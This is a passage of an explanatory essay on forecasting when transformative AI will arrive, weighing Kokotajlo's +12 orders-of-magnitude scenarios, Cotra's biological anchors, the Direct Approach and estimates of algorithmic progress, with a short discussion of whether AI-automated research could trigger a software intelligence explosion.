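| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 10^17 | 3 × 10^24 | 30 billion |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 million |

Even the highest estimate leaves enough compute for about 1,800 generations of 1,800 brains. Knowing what software to run is the harder problem. In a report published by the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith warns that a computer as powerful as the brain can match the brain's abilities only with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

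### The worm that should cost three dollars

Shah put this problem in a form that is easy to check. The nematode's 302 neurons are a tiny fraction of a human brain. Using Kokotajlo's method on the worm, with 100 generations of 100 simulated worms and one day of life for each, would take

302 × (1.2 × 10^6) × 86,400 × 10^4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

Shah estimated in 2021 that this would cost about three dollars. Researchers also know how the worm's neurons connect. He asked why, if the method could produce a human-level mind, nobody had used it to produce a worm.

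Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate, neuron for neuron, than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same arrangement, so its genes could give each neuron special instructions. Human genes can't do that for 10^11 neurons and must rely on general rules, which a search might find more easily. He also stressed that Neuromorph only has to produce something that works, not copy anyone. He suspected that scientists who study worms had little interest in a crude search that would teach them nothing about real worms.

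The point about genes is a good one, but it makes little difference. Kokotajlo thought it might make worms up to a thousand times more expensive per neuron, and the experiment would still cost only $3,000. A team led by Suzuki had tried something like the crude search in 2005, using simulated evolution to set the unknown values in a model worm, and the result showed some wormlike behaviour. Kokotajlo said that this might already count as success for his purposes, while Shah's impression was that nobody had yet made anything as impressive as a real worm. Neither had studied the research in depth.

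Shah's deeper objection was that the plan leaves too much unspecified. For instance, someone must decide how the neurons connect to one another and how signals from the outside world reach them. Developers who guess will probably get gibberish, and they don't have enough compute to search through all the possibilities. A blind search through 10^10 brains can settle only about 33 yes-or-no choices, because 2^33 is about 10^10. Selection over many generations can settle far more, but only if a slightly better brain gets a slightly better score. That won't happen if nearly all the early brains produce gibberish and score about the same.

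Kokotajlo replied that neural networks tend to work even when people design them badly, so he expected Neuromorph to do at least as well as an ordinary network of the same size. This makes complete failure less likely, but Neuromorph's main purpose is to help if ordinary networks lack something that brains have. If it ends up working like an ordinary network, it will lack the same thing and won't serve that purpose.

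### Existing brain models

A former neuroscientist who joined this argument thought the missing details were already known. *What more compute does for brain-like models*, his longer answer to Shah, compares three kinds of model of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that people use for language and mathematics. The company Numenta builds networks that copy a few features of the cortex. Spiking neural networks use artificial neurons that send brief pulses, as real neurons do. The Swiss Blue Brain Project built the most detailed models, with about 20,000 equations for each neuron.

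The post assumes that half a neocortex would be enough, since children who lose half their brain to surgery for severe epilepsy can recover close to normal function. It estimates that simulating 15 years of childhood in a spiking network with 13 billion neurons would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or perhaps ten times that if the simplified neurons leave out something important. By this estimate, the experiment doesn't require the trillionfold increase in compute, because Grok 4's training used at least ten times as much compute as the experiment would.

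But its author gave the spiking network and Numenta's approach only about a 5% chance each of producing general intelligence, even with a trillion times more compute. He gave Blue Brain 95%, because he believed its model already included whatever makes the human cortex intelligent. Shah predicted it would fail. Kokotajlo, who had good reason to welcome the argument, wasn't convinced either, and asked for a list of ways it could go wrong and a probability for each.

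The 95% seems much too high. According to the post, nobody had shown that the Blue Brain model could perform a task. The project also concentrated on rodents, and the largest of its models mentioned in the post has 219,000 neurons, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a human neocortex. A model can include many details and still get an important one wrong, and the usual way to find out is to see whether it learns.

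More recent work on vision suggests that adding compute isn't enough to find such errors. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025) compared more than 600 artificial networks with the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. As the networks grew, their behaviour became steadily more like that of primates, but the match between their internal activity and recordings from real neurons stopped improving. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants capable AI, but it is bad news for a project that hopes to find out what the brain does differently by giving ever larger models more compute.

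### Compute or knowledge

Of the three projects, Crystal Nights is most clearly limited by compute. With enough of it, developers could repeat evolution without understanding intelligence, provided that evolution wasn't lucky. The fairy's compute isn't enough for that, so they would also need to know where to start, what to reward and how simple the simulated world can be. Skunkworks would make good use of the compute wherever engineers already know the physics and can say exactly what they want, but elsewhere it would soon have to wait for experiments. Neuromorph has plenty of compute by most estimates, but it lacks a description of the brain good enough for the search to improve.

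These shared gaps weaken the case for treating the projects as independent chances of success. In a later comment, Kokotajlo guessed that if scaling laws broke down, there would be about a 15% chance that Crystal Nights and OmegaStar would both fail, and an independent chance of about 30% that the others would fail. Multiplying the two leaves about a 95% chance that at least one project works. But if nobody in 2020 knew how to recognise and reward the first signs of general intelligence, that would hurt the evolved creatures and the simulated brains alike. In the extreme case, where the other projects fail whenever Crystal Nights and OmegaStar both do, the chance that at least one works would be about 85%.

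## How much compute transformative AI would need

Kokotajlo's five projects all use 10^35 FLOP. To forecast a date, you also need to know how likely smaller and larger amounts of compute are to be enough. Ajeya Cotra estimated these probabilities in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive.

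Her forecast depends on the training requirement, the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model using only the knowledge of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she gave it as a probability distribution over powers of ten. For any amount of compute, the distribution gives the chance that it would be enough. The median is the amount at which that chance reaches 50%. The chance that developers have enough compute rises as they buy more of it and as researchers find better methods, which shift the whole distribution toward smaller amounts.

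### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts with how much computation a transformative model would do while running. She measures this per subjective second, the time the model takes to do as much thinking as a person does in one second. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's. She multiplies it by ten, to 10^16, to allow for 2020 network designs needing more computation than the brain.

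Cotra next estimates the number of parameters. In a typical network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 operations per input. She expects a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

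The cost of training follows from the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The number of training samples is K × P^α, where K and α describe how quickly the need for data grows with the size of a network. H is the horizon length, the time a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This is almost no time for predicting the next word, but may be years for running a business.

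About 10^15 samples, or three for each parameter, roughly reproduces Cotra's results. With a horizon of one second, training takes

10^16 × 1 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP

and with a horizon of 10^7 seconds, about four months, it takes

10^16 × 10^7 × 10^15 = 10^38 FLOP

In the second case, the model would need about 300 trillion years of subjective experience. Cotra expected it would have to run thousands of steps a second, because training would otherwise take far too long.

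The number of samples is uncertain too. Cotra wrote before DeepMind trained Chinchilla, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give this network 6 × 10^15 samples if each token counts as one sample, so training would take about six times as much compute. That difference is less than one order of magnitude, while the choice of horizon spans seven orders of magnitude. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

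Cotra had good reasons for taking short horizons seriously. A company could train a language model on ordinary text, then on transcripts of customer service calls, and then improve it with customers' ratings. Much of what the model has to learn, such as how to write a sensible sentence, needs only a few words of context. Cotra thought models trained on short horizons could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or at least make it much more efficient. Code-completion programs already seemed a little useful to her in 2020.

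The case for long horizons is that transformative work may depend on abilities such as planning and cooperating well, which people may have only because natural selection tested their ancestors over whole lifetimes. If so, a model might need tests of similar length, though researchers may find ways to shorten them, for instance by rewarding intermediate steps.

### Six anchors and one median

Cotra called each of her six starting points a biological anchor. Three use the calculation above, with short, medium and long horizons. The fourth is the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, which is 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years). The genome anchor still assumes the model uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but that it has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is less than a billion. The model therefore needs far fewer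 samples, though each one covers a long horizon. The last anchor is the computation performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Central figure (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24, from brain computation alone | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | about 10^34.5 | 30% |
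| Neural network, long horizon | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | about 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

The weights below the medium-horizon network total 35%, as do the weights above it, so the median falls within that network's range. Kokotajlo estimated the median at about 10^35 FLOP by holding a ruler to Cotra's chart. He thought that between 45% and 55% of the distribution actually lay below 10^35.

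The weights are based on judgement, not experiment. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky nevertheless calls Cotra's forecast the one he finds most informative, with some caveats. Kokotajlo also thought it was excellent. He began writing up various disagreements with it, but found that some hardly changed the result while others changed it a great deal. He then wrote only about the one that mattered most, which was the share of the distribution below 10^35.

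### Kokotajlo's answer and what it does to the date

Kokotajlo's second question, how likely transformative AI is with 10^35 FLOP, is meant to find this share. Cotra's answer is about 50%, and Kokotajlo's was 90%. He wrote in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that his own reasoning gave 99%, but he lowered this to allow for unknown problems and other people's judgement. After talking to several sceptics, he moved closer to 80%.

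Cotra told him that 80% also seemed plausible to her, but she was adjusting down for biases and unknown problems. So a good part of the gap between their estimates may come from how much each allows for being wrong, rather than from different beliefs about brains or neural networks.

Carlsmith's answer was 65%. Another alignment researcher said 70%, based on a 90% chance that 10^35 FLOP could in principle produce transformative AI and an 80% chance that developers would learn to use that much compute in time. Kokotajlo replied that the 80% should be left out, which would make the researcher's answer 90%. He was asking what the ideas of 2020 could do with enough compute, and the sudden increase in compute was only a hypothetical for posing that question.

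He also polled his readers, expecting many answers between 10% and 50%, but at first everyone agreed with him. This is weak evidence about what experts think, because people who vote in a poll under a forum post have usually just read the post's argument.

Kokotajlo worked through an example to show how putting more probability below 10^35 changes the median date. If you accept Cotra's distribution but put 80% of it below 10^35 instead of 50%, you multiply every probability below that point by 1.6 and every probability above it by 0.4. Cotra's forecast reached a 30% chance of transformative AI shortly after 2040. Multiplying by 1.6 raises this to 48%, so your median date is a little after 2040, while hers was a little after 2050.

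The same method works for other answers:

| Share below 10^35 FLOP | Multiplier | Point in Cotra's forecast that becomes the median |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50%, shortly after 2050 |
| 65% | 1.3 | 38% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 31%, shortly after 2040 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 28% |

Going from 80% to 90% moves the median much less than going from 50% to 65%, so it hardly matters here which of Kokotajlo's two answers is right.

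The method makes the probability drop fourfold at 10^35, from 1.6 times Cotra's just below that point to 0.4 times just above it, though the point has no special importance. Kokotajlo pointed this out and thought a realistic distribution would start tapering off before 10^35, which would put more of the probability at lower amounts of compute and make the median somewhat earlier. For comparison, he also tried changing only Cotra's hardware assumption, so that prices kept falling at the old pace of Moore's law, and her median moved only to about 2045.

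### How 10^35 could fall short

In the original post, Kokotajlo could think of only one sort of reason why all five projects might fail. Transformative AI might require some special mental structure that only a blind search could find, and the search might be too large even for Crystal Nights. He later added that the scaling laws might break, and put the chance of this at 20% before training compute had grown a millionfold. In that case, he thought Amp(GPT-7) would have about an 80% chance of failing, and OmegaStar would probably fail too.

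A 20% chance that the scaling laws break lowers his overall probability by only one to three percentage points, because his guesses for the other projects still left an 85% to 95% chance that something would work, depending on how often they would fail together. Most of the doubt in his 80% or 90% estimate must therefore come from somewhere else.

The researcher who answered 70% did not expect Amp(GPT-7) to work. The researcher thought that by the time a model was nine orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3, nearly all its remaining error would be noise that no model can predict. Training would become very expensive for very little gain, so developers would do something smarter with the compute. Kokotajlo accepted the point about noise but said he cared more about the "Amp" than the "7", meaning what developers could build out of many calls to the model. He also didn't count "we would do something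 smarter" as a failure, which is fair because he is asking whether 10^35 FLOP is enough by any method.

A project could also work without being transformative. When Kokotajlo asked others for their numbers, he gave an example of how someone might arrive at roughly 60%, by assigning a 25% chance that the game players and language models fail and a 25% chance that they work but don't amount to transformative AI. The second possibility deserves more attention than his post gives it, because he wrote little about what the systems would do once trained.

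### What success at +12 implies about +6

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed the post in 2021. They objected that its argument mattered for timelines only if a trillion times more compute could plausibly arrive soon. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't believe it would arrive soon, but he argued that if 10^35 FLOP would very probably be enough for transformative AI, that makes it more likely that 10^29 would be enough too, and developers might well reach 10^29. He was quite confident that if this smaller, millionfold increase was enough with 2020's ideas, transformative AI would arrive by 2030.

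One reviewer admitted misreading the post but still saw no reason to change their view. The reviewer argued that all the post's scenarios use something like the full twelve orders of magnitude of extra compute, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether six would be enough, just as showing that a trillion dollars would pay for something is no evidence that a million dollars would.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. Suppose you hear that a town is building a bridge, and you have no idea whether it will take a hundred tons of steel or a billion. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You rule out larger amounts and spread the probability you had given them over all the amounts that remain, not just those near 450,000 tons. Even a few hundred tons therefore becomes more likely than before.

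Another participant in the exchange gave an example where this doesn't follow. You toss two coins. If the first is heads, you score one point. If it is tails, you score two points when the second is heads and three when it is tails. The chances of one, two and three points are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. You then see that the second coin is heads, which rules out three points. The tosses are independent, so the chance of one point is still 50%, and the whole 25% from three points moves to two points. Spreading that 25% in proportion over the remaining scores would wrongly raise the chance of one point to 67%.

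The same could be true of AI. Someone might think that transformative AI is possible with at most five more orders of magnitude of compute only if a particular approach works, and give that approach a 20% chance. A good argument that a quite different approach works with twelve more orders of magnitude shouldn't change that 20%. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a fair amount of sense, but he doubted that it described the real situation. He thought the hypothesis that current methods scale applies to every amount of compute from one extra order of magnitude upwards, so evidence for it at +12 is also some evidence for it at +6. The other participant's probability for the low range had risen very slightly.

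The coin example is correct, so a higher probability in answer to Kokotajlo's question doesn't by itself make early dates more likely. It does so only if the extra probability spreads over the smaller increases in compute. Kokotajlo acknowledged that if you put all of it between 9 and 12 orders of magnitude, your chance of transformative AI in the next few years doesn't change.

Kokotajlo had a better argument about the shape of the distribution. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that transformative AI would need at most 12 orders of magnitude more compute (+12), but only a 20% chance that +6 would be enough. They have to fit 60% into the six orders of magnitude between, about 10% for each, leaving only 20% for everything beyond. Kokotajlo asked how anyone could know enough about AI to think the requirement so much more likely to fall at +11 than at +13. One reviewer found the drop reasonable,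 because if a trillion times more compute failed, something would have to be fundamentally wrong with the approach, and another factor of ten would hardly fix it. That justifies a low probability at +13, but it doesn't explain why +5 should be so unlikely.

Kokotajlo thought that anyone who gave an 80% chance that 12 more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for transformative AI should give at least 50% for nine and perhaps 25% for six. He himself thought the first six orders of magnitude deserved about as much probability as the next six. Carlsmith also gave 25% for six, although his probability for 12 was lower.

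### Doubts about the anchors

When they argued about Neuromorph, Kokotajlo asked Shah for a positive reason to think that the missing details were too numerous for 10^35 FLOP, given that developers only need something that works, not a replica of a brain. Shah replied that his reasons were basically those in Cotra's report. Besides his point that engineers rarely outdo evolution, he argued that evolution's design takes a lot of compute and that reproducing it with current technology might take more than twelve additional orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought these claims were either false or irrelevant, depending on how he read them, and said he would go back to the report.

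Cotra's figures already include a small allowance for inferior design, the factor of ten between the brain and the model. If the right factor were a thousand, F would be a hundred times larger. The network would probably also have about a hundred times more parameters and need up to a hundred times more samples. The larger F and the extra samples would together raise the medium-horizon figure from 10^34.5 to as much as 10^38.5. So Shah's worry could easily matter, but nobody has a good way to measure how much worse than the brain a network is until somebody builds a network that does the same job.

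Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, rejected the method altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. The brain is one design that evolution happened to find, and a different design might need far more or far less computation. Cotra's model lets better methods lower the requirement gradually, but Yudkowsky doubted that a real change of method would be gradual. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many people could by 1920.

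He also argued that this should make the dates earlier, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right about the dates, but the new way of building AI has yet to appear, since progress up to 2026 mostly followed measurable trends in compute and efficiency. Models that reason at length before answering did change the pace in 2024, but they are still trained neural networks.

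Kokotajlo's question partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection. You can doubt that the brain is any guide to how much compute AI needs and still have an opinion on what a large game-playing model or language model would do with 10^35 FLOP of training. But you lose the one thing the anchors provided, a reason to choose one compute estimate over another without having to imagine the system.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that the forecast had many parts but depended on only one or two of them. If Moore's law continues for long enough, developers will have enough compute for almost any anchor, even a rerun of evolution, so the elaborate distribution adds little to the assumption about hardware. Astral Codex Ten never found this entirely convincing, because a forecast can take an assumption for granted and still be useful for working out the date it implies. But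 it agrees that one or two parts mattered most, and it attributes most of Cotra's apparent error, a date that now looks roughly twenty years too late, to her rough figure for algorithmic progress.

Two calculations support Nostalgebraist. Cotra's forecast barely changes if you discard every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. And when Kokotajlo later guessed that Carlsmith's median was about +10 orders of magnitude, he entered that number in an online forecasting model with its own assumptions about investment and research, and got 2033. Under Cotra's assumptions, a much larger shift, raising the probability that the requirement is below 10^35 from 50% to 80%, had only brought the date forward to 2040. The requirement matters a great deal for whether scaling works at all, but the date depends at least as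 much on the speed of progress toward it.

### An estimate without biology

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the compute needed from scaling laws alone. They ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the judge still couldn't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model could presumably do much of the intellectual work that goes into one. They treat the compute for such a model as an upper limit, since a system can do a job well without imitating people perfectly.

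The removable part of a model's loss shows how quickly an ideal judge gathers evidence. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence. Each token of text supplies an average amount equal to the removable loss. With the corrected scaling law, GPT-3's removable loss is 0.19, so an ideal judge would need only

2.2 / 0.19 ≈ 12 tokens

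A trillion times GPT-3's compute is about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. At that scale, the removable loss falls to roughly 0.0013 and the judge needs about 1,700 tokens, or a few pages.

Human judges are much slower than this ideal judge, and the answer depends heavily on how much slower they are. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the same scaling law gives:

| Text a human judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Training compute (FLOP) |
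|---|---|
| the same amount | 6 × 10^39 |
| 10 times as much | 10^34 |
| 100 times as much | 3 × 10^28 |

Some evidence favours the lower figures. OpenAI showed people news articles of about 500 words, some written by GPT-3 and some by journalists, and they identified the source correctly only 52% of the time. That suggests they needed more than 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, which would put the requirement near 10^30 FLOP or lower. But these were ordinary readers judging short news articles. A chemist checking a chemistry paper would be a much better judge, and would also care whether the results were true, which a model can't ensure just by writing convincingly.

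So leaving out biology doesn't make the estimate more precise. The table covers eleven orders of magnitude, more than the range from Cotra's short-horizon network to evolution, and the result again depends mostly on one number that nobody has measured well. The method also assumes that the scaling law's floor is right and that the law holds far beyond the models researchers fitted it to.

### What the systems of 2026 rule out

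Evidence from real models can rule out low estimates much more easily than high ones. If developers train a model with a certain amount of compute and nothing transformative follows, that amount was probably too small. A high estimate like the evolution anchor can be ruled out only if someone builds transformative AI with less compute.

The lifetime anchor has fared worst. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times the 10^24 that a brain performs while growing up, yet no AI system has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The economy may need more time to make use of today's models, but a model that learned as efficiently as a child would have needed far less compute to get this far.

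Astral Codex Ten also rules out a horizon of seconds, because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. It argues that a horizon of years is probably unnecessary, because companies can divide most long projects among people who each work on them for less than a year. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement.

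This argument mixes two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act during training before it gets feedback on how well it did. Developers have trained models mostly to predict the next token, with a horizon of well under a second, and then to solve problems that a program can check. The resulting models complete some tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short feedback during training can produce longer-range abilities, which supports Cotra's lower-compute anchors and counts against her long-horizon one. The short-horizon figure of 10^31 FLOP is about 20,000 times Grok 4's compute, so no known training run has tested it.

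Better methods narrow that gap, because Cotra's requirement assumes the knowledge available in 2020. Astral Codex Ten cites an Epoch AI estimate that each FLOP has become three times as useful every year, or about 240 times as useful over five years. By that estimate, Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, so developers have already covered the first six of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude.

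If they have done so without producing transformative AI, anyone who gave those six orders of magnitude a lot of probability should lower their probability that +12 would be enough. Someone who gave 25% by +6 and 80% by +12 would have 55 of the remaining 75 points between the two, or 73%. Kokotajlo's equal split, with 40% in each half, would leave 40 out of 60, or 67%. Carlsmith's figures would leave 40 out of 75, or about 53%. All three move closer to Cotra's original 50%, although the abilities that models gained along the way are a reason to raise them again. The update also depends on the threefold annual gain. If the true gain were twofold, Grok 4 would be equivalent to less than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and part of the first six orders of magnitude would still be untested.

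## Better algorithms as a substitute for compute

Cotra's training requirement assumes the knowledge of 2020, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Forecasters combine this progress with the growth of training compute in a single number:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a base year

If methods have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2020. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Training compute that grows 5× a year increases by 0.70 orders of magnitude annually, and methods that improve 3× a year add another 0.48. Together they would cover Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude in about ten years, compared with about seventeen for training compute alone.

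### Measuring efficiency

Researchers measure gains from better algorithms by choosing a fixed result, such as a test score, and working out how many FLOP it took to reach it in different years. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Cotra's summary, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, they rebuilt leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year.

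For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used published results instead of retraining old models. It fitted scaling laws that allow for better methods over time to more than 200 evaluations on two standard tests of text prediction, covering 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3× down to 1.8× a year. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

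Estimates based on recent models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and by a factor of 57 in a weighted average of the levels.

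| Estimate | Fixed result | Period | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | text prediction score | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| MIRI, median | benchmark index score | 2023–2025 | 16× |
| MIRI, weighted average | benchmark index score | 2023–2025 | 57× |

### Why the figures differ

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing result. Catching up is easier than going first, because developers can use the leading model to write training data for a smaller one and they know that the result is possible. Forecasters of the first transformative model need to know the gain at the frontier, which is how much further better methods can take a developer with a given amount of compute. The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon other developers could build a similar model for less.

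The estimates also cover different parts of training. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which pretraining improves directly. A benchmark score also reflects everything developers do afterwards, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute, though a reasoning model uses much more compute when it answers. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers tune their models to the tests, or because test questions end up in the training data.

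MIRI's method is also sensitive to a handful of models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives separate estimates that range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The highest comes from models released within seven months of each other, and the lowest from two models released five weeks apart. A commenter suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both trained with a great deal of compute, but withdrew the objection after removing them lowered the weighted average only to 44× and left the median at 16×.

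The post's author and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggested. The author expected a gain of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, would fall from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a gain of about 13×. Both thought 3× was too low for catching up to existing models, which is compatible with a 3× gain at the frontier.

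The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain even within a single field. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a 2022 estimate that algorithms for computer vision improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, with an 80% interval from about 1.8× to 6×. It then adds an adjustment because progress toward transformative AI may be faster or slower than progress in recognising images.

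Counting FLOP misses some useful inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of methods for handling long texts. In principle, the original transformer could handle a text of any length, but its memory demands would have left the chips almost idle on all but fairly short texts. Methods that fix this may not reduce the number of operations, but training a model to work on long documents would be impractical without them.

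### Gains that grow with scale

The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had measured. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

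They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of language network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. In small runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer with all its later improvements was 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to only 76.

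To explain the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's removable loss fell faster as compute increased. If that loss is proportional to C^(−α) for the LSTM and C^(−β) for the transformer, where C is training compute, then the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer by a factor proportional to

C^(β/α − 1)

If β were 20% larger than α, the factor would grow as C^0.2, so 100,000 times more compute would make the transformer's advantage ten times larger without any new invention. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one. When the team tested the transformer's later improvements together, their advantage barely grew in this way.

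The other gain that grows with scale is DeepMind's advice to increase parameters and training text at the same rate. In small runs it differs little from OpenAI's earlier advice, but in large runs the earlier advice wastes a lot of compute. Extending both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The three factors cover the transformer, the better balance of parameters and text, and everything else. Gundlach and colleagues give the total as 3,360, or 2.1× a year, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. They note that the 22,000 may be too high because models with more compute also tend to use newer methods. They cite Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this could lower it by about a factor of ten, to roughly 2,200, which is below their own 3,360.

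The 3,360 figure is an extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the estimate over several orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs carefully, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team also didn't test training data, which may account for much of what is missing. One study they cite claims a tenfold gain from its own collection of web text, though it found most older collections within a factor of three of each other.

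If they are right, the benefit of better algorithms has depended heavily on how much compute a developer has. Somebody training at 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20× over a decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have provided. The annual rate also depends on which older method you compare with. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant advantage of about 2× over ordinary transformers.

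### If hardware growth stopped

Some of the apparently steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from growth in compute. If training runs stopped getting larger, the advantage of existing methods would stop growing too, and further gains would have to come from new methods. Those would also be harder to find, because a method that helps mainly in large runs can look ordinary, or even harmful, when researchers test it in small ones.

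This matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and keep speeding up progress through better software alone. As Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out, such a process could make AI extremely powerful very quickly even without additional chips. Many models of it depend on a quantity called r:

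r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because improvements feed back strongly enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and slows if r is below 1. A company that estimates r while its training runs are growing will overestimate it, because part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this error is probably small. He explains why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods could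 match that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

Since r depends on growth rates, the logarithms matter, and in this example r falls by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would become 1.5, which still implies an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which doesn't. Even a modest correction could therefore change the conclusion if r is close to 1. Davidson expects a modest correction because he thinks companies compare each model with a fairly recent one, before compute has had time to grow much. A comparison with methods from ten years earlier could be far more misleading. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

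### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra relied mainly on the AlexNet result but assumed slower progress than it showed. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on raising scores on a narrow, well-defined test, but they can't do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also require progress on several separate problems, such as language and vision. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her forecast.

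According to Astral Codex Ten, Ajeya Cotra assumed that methods would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%, or a factor of three. The blog attributes the gap to AlexNet's accuracy being a low target with few easy improvements left to find, while the best models of the day still had a lot of room for improvement. Gains that grow with scale would also produce such a gap. By 2019, matching AlexNet took only about 10^16 FLOP, whereas a forecast of transformative AI depends on the gain in runs many orders of magnitude larger.

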